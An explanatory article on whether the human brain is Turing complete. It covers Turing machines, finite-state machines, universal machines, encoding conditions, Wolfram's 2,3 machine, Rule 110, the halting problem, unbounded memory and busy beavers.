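# Is the human brain Turing complete? The formal definition, the unlimited-memory requirement and the looser everyday usage

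## Turing machines and finite-state machines

A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine. A Turing machine is an abstract calculating device that the British mathematician Alan Turing introduced in 1936 and modelled on a person. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers often describe the human brain as Turing complete, sometimes adding "in practice", even though the formal definition requires more memory than any finite object has.

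In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did numerical calculation by rote, following fixed rules, and many thousands of them worked in business, government and research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Turing studied this work because of a problem in logic. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method that would settle, for any formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"), whether it is provable. Proving that no such method exists requires an exact definition of a mechanical method. Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by asking what a person does when calculating by rule, and then designing a machine to do the same work.

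### From the clerk to the machine

Turing's clerk writes symbols on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book. The two-dimensional layout is only a convenience, so Turing puts all the squares in a single line. The clerk uses a finite number of different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing gives the example of two numbers, one written with sixteen nines and the other with fifteen. Nobody can see at a glance whether they are the same, so the clerk has to compare them digit by digit, perhaps ticking off each one in pencil. Between glances, the clerk's attention can shift only a limited distance along the paper.

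The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on what Turing calls the clerk's "state of mind". He assumes that only finitely many states of mind matter, for much the same reason as with the symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. Turing also imagines a clerk who does one step at a time and forgets everything in between. This clerk can still finish the calculation by writing a note after each step on how to go on. The note replaces the state of mind, which is therefore whatever the clerk must carry over from one step to the next.

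Each of these features has a counterpart in the machine. The paper becomes the *tape*, an endless line of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite set. The clerk's glance becomes a reading head, which rests on one square at a time. (Turing first gives the machine as wide a view as the clerk's, then observes that a machine with a one-square view can do the same calculation.) The states of mind become a finite list of internal states. The clerk's rules become a rule table, which gives, for each pairing of a state and a symbol, the symbol to write, the direction the head moves, and the next state. The states and the rule table together make up the *control*, which is finite and does not change during the calculation.

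Computer scientists now usually call a Turing machine's tape its memory, but Turing drew the parallel differently. In 1936 he wrote that the justification for his definitions lies in the fact that "the human memory is necessarily limited", which is puzzling if the limitless tape stands for human memory. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, explains that in Turing's comparison the clerk's own memory corresponds to the machine's finitely many states, while the tape corresponds to a notebook outside the clerk's head. On this reading, only the machine's control, not its tape, stands for the person.

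In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a Turing machine consists of four things: a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state s, and a transition function

δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

This function is the rule table written mathematically. It takes the current state and the symbol under the head, and returns the symbol to write, a move one square left (L) or right (R), and the next state.

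### A machine that adds 1

For example, the machine below adds 1 to a number written in binary, where the places stand for ones, twos, fours and so on instead of ones, tens and hundreds. It has two working states, SEEK and CARRY, and a HALT state in which it stops. The head starts on the leftmost digit in state SEEK. □ marks a blank square.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
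|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEK | 0 | 0 | right | SEEK |
| SEEK | 1 | 1 | right | SEEK |
| SEEK | □ | □ | left | CARRY |
| CARRY | 1 | 0 | left | CARRY |
| CARRY | 0 | 1 | left | HALT |
| CARRY | □ | 1 | left | HALT |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary (8 + 2 + 1). In state SEEK the head moves right over the digits without changing them until it reaches a blank. It then steps back onto the last digit, and the control switches to CARRY. The machine now adds 1 as one would on paper. One plus one is 10 in binary, so the 1 on the tape becomes a 0 and the carry moves one place to the left. The same thing happens at the next 1. When the head reaches a 0, that 0 becomes a 1, nothing remains to carry, and the machine stops. The parentheses in the trace mark the square under the head.

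| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SEEK | (1)011 |
| 1 | SEEK | 1(0)11 |
| 2 | SEEK | 10(1)1 |
| 3 | SEEK | 101(1) |
| 4 | SEEK | 1011(□) |
| 5 | CARRY | 101(1) |
| 6 | CARRY | 10(1)0 |
| 7 | CARRY | 1(0)00 |
| 8 | HALT | (1)100 |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. Each row of the trace is one *configuration* of the machine: the state of the control, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. The configuration determines everything that happens afterwards. Each step depends on the state as well as the symbol under the head. The head is on the same final 1 after three steps and again after five, but the machine leaves that 1 alone in SEEK and turns it into a 0 in CARRY.

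The machine uses the last line of the rule table for a number such as 111, or seven. The carry moves past the leftmost digit to a blank square, where the machine writes a new 1. The result, 1000, takes up one more square than the input. The same six lines work for a number of any length, as long as the tape has room, and take at most 2n + 2 steps for n digits.

A function is *computable* if some Turing machine always stops with the right value, whatever the input. The definition sets no limit on the machine's time or tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may be impossible to compute in practice, because they could require more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

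### Finite-state machines

*CMSC 28000 — Lecture 3*, a set of University of Chicago course notes, introduces the *finite-state machine* as a Turing machine whose head can only read and can only move to the right. These restrictions make it much weaker than an ordinary Turing machine. Because the head passes over the input once and writes nothing, the machine's only memory is its current state, which is one of a fixed, finite number of states.

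Erickson (2025), in *Finite-State Machines*, formally defines a finite-state machine as having five components: a finite set of input symbols, a finite set of states, a function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The answer is "yes" if the machine is in an accepting state when the input ends, and "no" otherwise. The modern form of this definition goes back to a 1959 paper by the computer scientists Michael Rabin and Dana Scott.

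A finite-state machine has a fixed amount of memory, but it can still handle numbers of any length in some tasks. For example, it can find the remainder when a binary number is divided by 7. It reads the digits from left to right and keeps only the remainder of the part read so far, so it needs just seven states, one for each possible remainder from 0 to 6. Storing the whole number before dividing would take more memory the longer the number is.

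This works because of how binary notation builds up a number. If the digits read so far make the number v, then reading one more digit d makes it 2v + d. Write v as 7k + r, where r is the remainder. Then 2v + d equals 14k + 2r + d, and since 14k is a multiple of 7, it has no effect on the remainder. The new remainder depends only on r and d:

new r = (2r + d) mod 7

where "mod 7" means the remainder on division by 7. Working this out for every case gives the machine's complete table.

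| Remainder so far | Next digit 0 | Next digit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |

Given 1100100, the binary form of one hundred, the machine starts at remainder 0 and goes through the states 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 1 and 2, one for each digit. It ends on 2, which is correct because 100 is 14 × 7 + 2. Schoolchildren do much the same thing in long division, except that they also write down the quotient. If the machine only has to test whether a number divides evenly by 7, remainder 0 is the one accepting state. The number of states grows with the divisor and not with the length of the input, so a number with a million digits takes a million steps but still needs only seven states. The same method works for other divisors. *Outline for Proving Automata Correct*, a set of slides from the University of North Carolina, uses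 it to specify a machine for division by 10,007, which is too large to draw practically but is completely described by the formula.

A finite-state machine can have a very large number of states. Erickson treats a Swiss railway clock as a finite-state machine with 720 states, one for each minute on its twelve-hour dial, and a Rubik's cube as one with 519,024,039,293,878,272,000, a figure that includes arrangements nobody can reach without taking the cube apart. No one could write out the cube's table by hand, but it is still the same kind of machine as the clock.

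By itself, the control of a Turing machine is a finite-state machine. The Turing machine also has an unlimited tape, where it can write, go back, read and rewrite. The tape matters because some tasks need a record that grows with the input, and no finite-state machine can do them.

### The universal machine

The adding machine above can only add 1. Turing proved that one fixed machine can do the work of all the others if it starts with a description of the machine it is to imitate. The description is that machine's rule table written as a string of symbols. In Turing's code, state number 2 becomes DAA, the symbol 0 becomes DC and the symbol 1 becomes DCC. If CARRY is state number 2, the rule "in CARRY, on reading 1, write 0, move left and stay in CARRY" becomes DAADCCDCLDAA. A *universal Turing machine* has such a description on one part of its tape and a record of the imitated machine's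 configurations on another. It searches the description for the rule that fits the latest configuration, writes out the next configuration, and repeats. Because these rules are on the tape rather than built into the control, the machine can copy and compare them like any other symbols, and a different description gives it a different job. Ordinary computers rely on this idea of a program as data whenever they load software into memory. The control can be small. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, describes a universal machine by the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky that uses only four symbols and 28 instructions.

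### The Church–Turing thesis

The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person can work out by following rules mechanically. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed a definition of calculability that looked quite different from Turing's but turned out to cover the same functions. The thesis cannot be proved like a theorem, because "following rules mechanically" is an informal idea. Turing said that arguments for it must in the end be appeals to intuition. The evidence is still strong. Other exact definitions have also led to the same class of functions, and no one has found a mechanical method that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

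The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a human clerk can calculate mechanically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method is mechanical if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result after finitely many steps, can be carried out by a human being with only pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Copeland complains that philosophers and cognitive scientists have often taken the thesis for a much broader claim about the limits of what any machine could compute, which neither Church nor Turing asserted. Dresner reads the thesis even more narrowly, as covering calculation that a person openly does with symbols but not the mental or physiological processes that go on inside the person meanwhile.

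## What Turing completeness formally requires

Turing's universal machine is the pattern for the general property. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, numbers the Turing machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and defines a universal machine U by the equation

U(⟨i, x⟩) = Tᵢ(x), for every i and every x

Here ⟨i, x⟩ is a single string that combines the number i, which identifies the machine Tᵢ, with its input x. The equation also implies that if Tᵢ runs forever on x, so does U on ⟨i, x⟩.

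Many systems do not work on strings, so the general definition includes encoding and decoding. A system is Turing complete, or "computationally universal", if there is a way to encode any Turing machine and its input as a starting condition of the system, and a way to decode the system's result into the machine's output. If the machine never stops, the system must never deliver a result. It is enough to show this for one universal Turing machine, since it can simulate all the others. Bédard's examples of Turing-complete systems include the programming language Python, the typesetting program TeX and the video game Minecraft.

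To be Turing complete, a single system must be able to do the work of every Turing machine. A definition that required only some system for each Turing machine would be trivial, because each machine is itself such a system. Someone could keep building separate machines, one to add 1, another to divide by 7, without any of them being Turing complete. A Turing complete system keeps its rules fixed and takes the program as part of its input, as the universal machine does.

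### The encoding must not do the computing

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, make the definition exact for cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states. At every tick of a clock all the cells change together, and each cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Let F be the change that one tick makes, and let T^t(c) be the configuration that a Turing machine T reaches from configuration c after t steps. The automaton simulates T if there are an encoder E, a decoder D and a delay function τ such that

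D((F^τ)^t(E(c))) = T^t(c), for every c and every t

The encoder turns T's configuration into a pattern of cells, the automaton runs, and the decoder turns the resulting pattern into the configuration T would have reached. The delay function gives the number of ticks that correspond to one step of T.

As it stands, this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose an automaton only shifts its whole row one cell to the left at each tick. The encoder can work out the entire run of T in advance and write the configurations in order along the row. As the row moves past a fixed point, the decoder reads off the right configuration each time. The equation then holds for any T, including a universal machine, even though the encoder did all the computing and the automaton only moved the results.

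The decoder, too, can do the computation that the automaton is supposed to do. In another of their examples, the automaton leaves the starting configuration unchanged and adds a 1 to a tally at every tick. The decoder counts the tally to get k, then runs T for k steps itself. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) gives an even simpler case, a machine that outputs its input, so whoever reads the output has to do all the computation.

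Cotler and colleagues therefore require the encoder and decoder to be computationally simpler than the computation they help attribute to the system. Formally, they limit the running time of both to a computable function of the length of the configuration being translated. Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) conclude in *Computational Dynamical Systems* that the idea of a Turing-universal system already presupposes some theory of how hard computations are. A claim of Turing completeness is always relative to a choice of encoder and decoder, so anyone who makes such a claim has to explain that choice.

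### Wolfram's 2-state, 3-symbol machine

Mathematicians argued over exactly this point in 2007. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, had offered 25,000 dollars to whoever could settle whether a certain very small Turing machine is universal. These are its only rules:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 2 | left | A |
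| A | 2 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 0 | 2 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 2 | right | B |
| B | 2 | 0 | right | A |

Alex Smith, a 20-year-old undergraduate in Birmingham, sent in a proof 47 days later. Wolfram recalls in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that the first version needed, in effect, a separate universal computer to prepare the tape, but Smith revised it and won the prize.

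Smith's *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine* shows that the machine can imitate any *cyclic tag system*, a simple rewriting procedure that can itself imitate any Turing machine. A cyclic tag system has a word made of 0s and 1s and a list of strings that it cycles through. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the word, adds the current string to the end if that symbol was a 1, and moves on to the next string. Starting from the word 110 with the strings 11, 0, 01 and the empty string, the word becomes 1011, then 0110, then 110, then 10.

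Smith first shows that, for any number of steps, some finite stretch of tape makes the small machine imitate the tag system for that many steps. He then places infinitely many such stretches end to end, each supporting a longer run than the last. After each stretch, the machine moves into the next and imitates the tag system again from the beginning, for more steps. The starting tape therefore holds an endless pattern that never repeats. Smith considers whether this pattern might already contain the computation, and argues that it does not, because a simple procedure that is clearly not universal turns each stretch into the next.

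Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was not convinced. *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (Pratt, 2007) considers a universal machine T and a modified copy that aborts as soon as it runs past the end of its input. The copy is not universal, because it can never use more tape than its input takes up. But suppose someone runs the copy repeatedly, adding one more blank square after the input each time. If T would halt, the copy will also halt once the input is long enough. Together, the runs achieve everything T does, even though the copy has limited power. Pratt argued that Smith's ever longer stretches might similarly make up for limited power in the 2,3 machine.

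Smith answered that his machine passes from one stretch to the next without anyone restarting it. In *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy* (2007), Pratt accepted that this was better than a restart by hand, but still asked why a universal machine should need to start over. A tape with a repeating pattern bothered him less, because a Turing machine with a few more states could write the pattern itself. Gifford (2007), in a message under the same title, pointed out that preparing an ordinary Turing machine's tape takes a finite amount of work. Smith's tape takes an infinite amount, so somebody must either finish it before the machine starts or keep supplying it while the machine runs.

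Wolfram (2007), in *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*, defended a looser standard. He wrote that a blank tape is only one pattern among many, and that the only robust test is whether preparing the pattern takes universal computation. He allowed that there might be a hierarchy of "levels of universality", and he did not know whether his machine is universal when the rest of the tape is blank. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, thought that Smith had proved universality in some non-trivial sense and that the prize rules had left open which one. That seems fair. The two sides mostly agreed on what the machine does, but disagreed about how much the tape may contribute before the machine itself no longer counts as universal. Smith's tape would not meet the conditions of Cotler and colleagues, which allow only backgrounds made of repeating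 patterns.

### Models and physical objects

Bédard's definition applies to a "system of symbolic manipulation", such as a programming language, a computer's instruction set or a cellular automaton. These are sets of rules that mathematicians can prove things about. A laptop or a brain is a physical object, so applying the definition to it requires first choosing which physical states stand for which symbols, which physical changes count as steps, and what the description leaves out. The answer can depend on these choices. A description of a laptop by the rules of the Python language is Turing complete, but a description of the same laptop as a fixed number of transistors, each on or off, is a finite-state machine.

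It is easy to call a system computationally universal without specifying a model of it. Shortly after defining symbol systems, Bédard writes that "Humans are computationally universal", but he doesn't specify a model of a human being. Neuroscientists have a similar problem. According to Cotler and Rezchikov, they often have to assume that a continuous system, such as a model of a brain, carries out a particular computation, although what this means is not completely clear.

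Turing equivalence is a stronger property than Turing completeness. A Turing complete system can do at least what Turing machines can do, while a Turing equivalent system can do exactly that and no more. Bédard describes an imaginary device, the Zeno machine, that is Turing complete but not Turing equivalent. It might perform its first operation in half a second, the next in a quarter of a second, the next in an eighth, and so finish infinitely many operations within one second. It can do whatever a Turing machine does and can also compute functions that no Turing machine can. Nobody knows how to build one, and every Turing complete system that anyone has built is also Turing equivalent, so people often treat the two terms as synonyms. The distinction matters for the brain because someone could hold that the brain is Turing complete and also that it does things no Turing machine can do.

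### Logic gates and function approximation

Two other results carry the word "universal" and sometimes serve as evidence that brains, or artificial neural networks, are Turing complete.

One concerns logic gates, components that take in one or two bits and put out a single bit. A NAND gate puts out 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers call it universal because connecting enough NAND gates can reproduce any table that assigns outputs to a fixed number of input bits. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, calls it a common misconception that this amounts to Turing completeness. A circuit without loops has a fixed number of input wires. With ten wires there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a look-up table with 1,024 rows would do the same job. No single circuit of this kind can find the remainder on division by 7 for numbers of every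 length, as the seven-state machine described earlier does. Each extra digit needs a new circuit, so someone has to choose the system after seeing the task. If the wires loop back, the gates can also store bits, as they do in a computer, but a fixed number of gates can store only a fixed number of bits, so the circuit is a finite-state machine.

The other result is the universal approximation theorem, which psychologists have also brought into arguments about the brain. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved an influential version in 1989, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. In a feedforward network, signals travel one way, from input units through one or more "hidden" layers to output units. The theorem implies that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one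 likes, provided the layer has enough units. For example, such a network can square every number between 0 and 10 with an error below 0.01.

But the network that squares numbers does nothing else. A different function, or a smaller permitted error, generally calls for a different network, with other connection strengths and perhaps more units. The theorem therefore allows the network to be chosen after the task, but Turing completeness requires the system to be fixed first. Each network also has a fixed number of inputs and always gives an answer after the same few stages, whereas a Turing complete system must be able to run for as long as the task requires, even for ever.

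### Small universal machines and Rule 110

Very simple systems can meet this demanding definition. In 1956 the American mathematician Claude Shannon asked how small a universal Turing machine could be, counting states and symbols, and researchers have competed over the answer ever since. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the results. The table gives the smallest number of states in the record-holding machines of that time. The last column covers "weakly" universal machines, whose tape may hold a fixed pattern that repeats forever on either side of the input.

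| Symbols | States, rest of tape blank | States, repeating pattern allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |

The smallest of these has two states and four symbols, and so at most eight rules. A repeating pattern on the tape helps because it can hold endless copies of the program. A universal machine usually marks symbols on the tape as it looks up an instruction, and has to restore them afterwards. If there is always a fresh copy ahead, it can skip the restoring and so needs fewer rules.

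A machine with two symbols and only two or three states is too small to be universal, at least if one of its rules is reserved for halting. Neary and Woods also report a claim, for which they found no published proof, that two states and three symbols are too few. Wolfram's machine does not contradict this claim, which covers only machines with a halting rule, because none of its six rules halts it. Neary and Woods conclude that calling a universal machine the smallest is meaningless without specifying exactly which kind of machine is meant.

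Wolfram had earlier conjectured that a cellular automaton called Rule 110 is universal, and Matthew Cook proved it. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of the cells to its left and right:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

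The name comes from the bottom row, 01101110, which is the number 110 written in binary. From a single 1 among 0s, the rule produces 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, growing to the left. On a suitable repeating background it produces small moving patterns called gliders. Cook arranged streams of gliders so that their collisions carry out the steps of a cyclic tag system. The program and the data are both in the starting row, and the eight-entry table never changes.

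Rule 110 itself does the computing in this construction, though the translation is so roundabout that one might suspect the encoding does. Cotler and colleagues checked this by writing out every stage, from Turing machine to tag system to Rule 110 and back. They proved that the encoder and decoder need only polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps they take grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the tape contents.

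Results like these do not prove that the brain, with its billions of neurons, is Turing complete, because a complex system is not necessarily Turing complete. Cotler and Rezchikov proved that a large class of chaotic systems, whose behaviour is extremely complicated, cannot simulate a universal machine in a way that survives small errors in the starting state, and neither can a class of very regular systems. Akhlaghpour finds it hard to believe that evolution would have missed something so easy to reach, but he restricts this argument to systems whose memory can grow as they work, and he doubts that standard neural network models qualify.

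### The halting problem

The most important consequence of Turing completeness is that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a machine could correctly answer, for any i and x, whether Tᵢ, the Turing machine numbered i, stops on input x. That machine could be used to build another, C, which takes a number i and determines whether Tᵢ stops on input i. C then loops forever if Tᵢ stops, and stops if Tᵢ doesn't.

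C is a Turing machine, so it has its own number, k. When C runs on input k, its construction makes it loop for ever if it stops, and stop if it loops for ever. Both cases are contradictions, so no machine can answer the halting question.

The undecidability of the halting problem carries over to every Turing complete system. A general method for predicting whether Python programs stop would also work for Turing machines, because a computation that always finishes can translate any Turing machine into a Python program. In a system with no halting state, such as Rule 110, the question becomes whether a specified pattern will ever appear.

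Undecidability means that no single method can answer every halting question, but individual cases can still be answered. The machine that adds 1, for example, always stops. Running a program long enough shows that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting shows that it will run for ever. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never stops, but mathematicians could be sure of that only after Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. For any finite list of halting questions, some look-up table contains the right answers.

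Rice's theorem, which Bédard also covers, extends undecidability beyond the halting problem. It implies that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what function a program computes, even whether the program adds 1. For any machine T and input x, one can write a program that first runs T on x, ignores the result, and then adds 1 to whatever number the user gave it. This program adds 1 if T stops on x, and otherwise never answers. A general method for recognising programs that add 1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

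## What "infinite memory" means

The halting problem has no general solution only because a Turing machine never runs out of tape. If the tape had a fixed length, a simple test could determine whether any given machine halts. "Infinite tape" means that the machine can always get more tape when it needs it, though the phrase is easy to misread as requiring an infinite store.

### Potential and actual infinity

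Turing wrote in 1948 that his machine has "an unlimited memory capacity obtained in the form of an infinite tape" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Turing machine*). But a computation that halts uses only a finite part of the tape, because the head moves one square at each step and so visits at most t + 1 squares in t steps. *Proof of Church's Thesis* (Casares, 2012) concludes that any computation that halts would also succeed on a machine with the same control and some finite tape.

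The length of tape needed depends on the computation. The machine that adds 1 visits at most n + 3 squares when the number has n digits. These are the n digits, one blank on the right, and two squares on the left if the carry runs off the end. A tape of 1,000 squares is therefore enough for every number of up to 997 digits, but a number of 998 digits may need one more square. No finite tape is long enough for every number, although each number needs only a finite amount of tape.

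Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished potential from actual infinity. A potentially infinite thing is finite at every moment but can always grow, like a count that can always go higher, while an actually infinite thing is infinite all at once. A Turing machine needs only the potential kind. As Akhlaghpour points out, a machine that starts with a finite tape and adds squares when it needs them is just as powerful as the standard machine. The added squares are blank, so no step depends on whether a square was always there or was attached a moment earlier. (Smith's tape for Wolfram's 2,3 machine is an exception, because its unvisited squares are not blank.) *Unbounded memory* means memory that is finite at every moment but has no limit fixed in advance by the system's own description.

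Some imaginary machines require an actual infinity. One is the infinite time Turing machine, which keeps computing after it has taken infinitely many steps. *Hypercomputation* explains that this machine has to store an infinite string of bits and then use it in further work. The definition of an ordinary Turing machine doesn't require this.

The idea that a finite machine can do unlimited calculation is older than Turing. In the nineteenth century, the English inventor Charles Babbage planned a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, he wrote that it met the conditions for a finite machine to make "calculations of unlimited extent".

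### Why no finite-state machine can check brackets

A machine whose memory can always grow can do things that no machine with a fixed memory can, however large. A standard example is checking whether brackets are balanced. The string (()()) is balanced because each opening bracket pairs with a later closing bracket and none are left over. The strings (() and )( are not balanced. A person can check a string by reading it from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The string is balanced if the count never falls below 0 and ends at 0.

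No finite-state machine can do this for every string. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle: if four letters go into three pigeonholes, one pigeonhole must hold at least two letters.

If we run any three-state machine four times from the start, giving it zero, one, two and then three opening brackets, at least two runs must end in the same state because there are only three. The machine's next state depends only on its present state and the next symbol, so it must treat those two runs identically from then on. The table shows how two ways of building the machine fail for this reason.

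| Design | State after 0, 1, 2 and 3 opening brackets | Counts that share a state | Strings that get the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts to 2 and stays there | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 2 and 3 | (()) and ((()) |
| Counts to 2, then goes back to 0 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0 and 3 | the empty string and ((( |

In both rows one string is balanced and the other is not, so the machine gets one of them wrong.

The same argument works for a machine with k states. There are k + 1 counts of opening brackets from 0 to k, so two different counts, m and n with m < n, must leave the machine in the same state. If m closing brackets follow, the machine gives the same answer in both cases, although the string that began with m opening brackets is balanced and the other still has n − m brackets open. The machine therefore gives a wrong answer on some string of at most 2k − 1 brackets. A machine with as many states as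 Erickson's Rubik's cube, about 5 × 10²⁰, would fail on some string of no more than about 10²¹ brackets.

A machine with a fixed number of states can check brackets in a string of any length if the nesting depth is limited. If the brackets never nest more than five deep, seven states are enough: one for each count of open brackets from 0 to 5, and one for strings that already contain an error. The machine fails on strings that nest more deeply than it was designed for, because its designer had to choose a maximum depth.

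### Why halting is decidable on a fixed tape

A finite-state machine receives its input from outside, one symbol at a time. Suppose instead that a machine has five working states, two symbols and only ten squares of tape, which must also hold the input. It can read and write freely on the tape, but the run ends if the head tries to leave it.

As *On the Universality of Memcomputing Machines* (2017) notes, a Turing machine with a finite tape has only finitely many configurations. Here there are 5 states, 10 head positions and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill the squares, so the number of configurations is

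5 × 10 × 1,024 = 51,200

In general, a machine with k states, m symbols and n squares has k × n × mⁿ configurations.

Suppose the machine has taken 51,200 steps without halting. Counting the one it started in, it has been in 51,201 configurations, so at least one of them has occurred twice. A configuration determines everything that happens next, so the machine repeats the steps between the two occurrences forever. It therefore either halts within 51,200 steps or never halts, and anyone can find out which by running it and counting the steps.

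This test fails on an endless tape because a machine can run forever without repeating a configuration. For example, a machine that writes a 1 on every square as it moves right never repeats a configuration, because each step adds another 1 to the tape.

It follows that no system with a fixed memory is Turing complete. If one were, we could find out whether any Turing machine T halts on input x by encoding T and x as the system's starting condition and running it until it either delivers a result or repeats a configuration. One of these must happen because the system has finitely many configurations. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof works for any finite number of configurations, however large. With 100 squares instead of ten, the machine above would have more than 6 × 10³² configurations, far too many to run through, but the proof would still apply.

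### The five-state busy beaver

The size of a machine's control says little about how much tape it will need. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game to show this kind of behaviour in very small machines. Players start two-symbol Turing machines with a given number of states on a blank tape and ignore the ones that never halt. In one version of the game, the winner is the machine that takes the most steps before it halts. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine in 1989, with 0 standing for a blank square:

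| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, left, go to A |

In its first seven steps, the machine writes four 1s, erases two of them, and ends on a new blank square to the left. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, having visited 12,289 squares. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, show that no five-state, two-symbol machine that halts when started on a blank tape takes more steps or visits more squares.

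This machine's control is the same size as that of the ten-square machine, which cannot run for more than 51,200 steps and then halt. By the configuration formula, a five-state, two-symbol machine needs at least 19 squares to run for 47,176,870 steps without repeating a configuration. This machine uses 12,289 squares, each holding one bit. Its rule table can be specified in 44 bits, because there are about 16.7 trillion possible tables of this size.

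The proof is a computer program in Coq, a system that checks every logical step. After leaving out duplicates and rules that a machine never reaches, it examines 181,385,789 machines. Of these, 48,379,894 halt, all by step 47,176,870. Proving that the others never halt was the difficult part, since a machine on an endless tape need not repeat a configuration. For most of the harder cases, the program finds a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the rules never lead out of. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them takes more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps to settle into a pattern that it repeats forever, shifting along the tape each time. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. An online group, mostly people without academic posts, finished the proof in 2024.

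With six states the numbers become far larger. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a machine that a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025 halts with more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 ones on its tape, so it needs at least that many squares. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. 10↑↑10↑↑8 is a tower of 10s whose height is 10↑↑8, and the full number is a tower whose height is 10↑↑10↑↑8. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes such numbers as physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

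No computable formula can give an upper limit on how much tape a machine with a given number of states might use before halting. Suppose a computable formula f(n) did limit the number of squares that an n-state, two-symbol machine could visit before halting. A machine that halts would then pass through at most n × f(n) × 2^f(n) configurations, so running any machine for that many steps would show whether it ever halts. This would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is also undecidable because a machine can begin by writing its own input.

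### Memory that the description does not limit

Akhlaghpour thinks the usual division into "finite" and "infinite" machines is misleading. He suspects that part of the confusion comes from the title of Minsky's 1967 book, *Finite and Infinite Machines*. In his view, a Turing machine is different because its memory is "unbounded by the system's description", meaning that its rules specify how to use the memory but not how much there is. He writes that a universal system must be able to recruit more memory during a computation, or after receiving its input.

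In the bracket problem, a seven-state machine can check brackets nested up to five deep. Checking them six deep takes another state and new entries in the table, which makes it a different machine. A Turing machine can check any depth with the same few rules by crossing brackets off. It moves right to the first closing bracket, crosses it out, goes back left to the nearest opening bracket that it has not crossed out, crosses that out too, and repeats. The string is balanced if every closing bracket has a matching opening bracket and no opening bracket is left at the end.

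In 1993 F. van der Velde argued that because physical systems are finite, they should be modelled as finite-state machines rather than Turing machines. Akhlaghpour replies that a finite-state machine is also an idealisation. The definition of the machine that divides by 7 sets no limit on how many digits it reads, how long it runs or how much energy it uses. With such limits, there would be only finitely many possible inputs, and a look-up table could replace the machine. Yet people still find finite-state machines useful for describing real devices. He argues that limits on memory, like limits on time and energy, should be treated as practical matters separate from the question of what a system computes.

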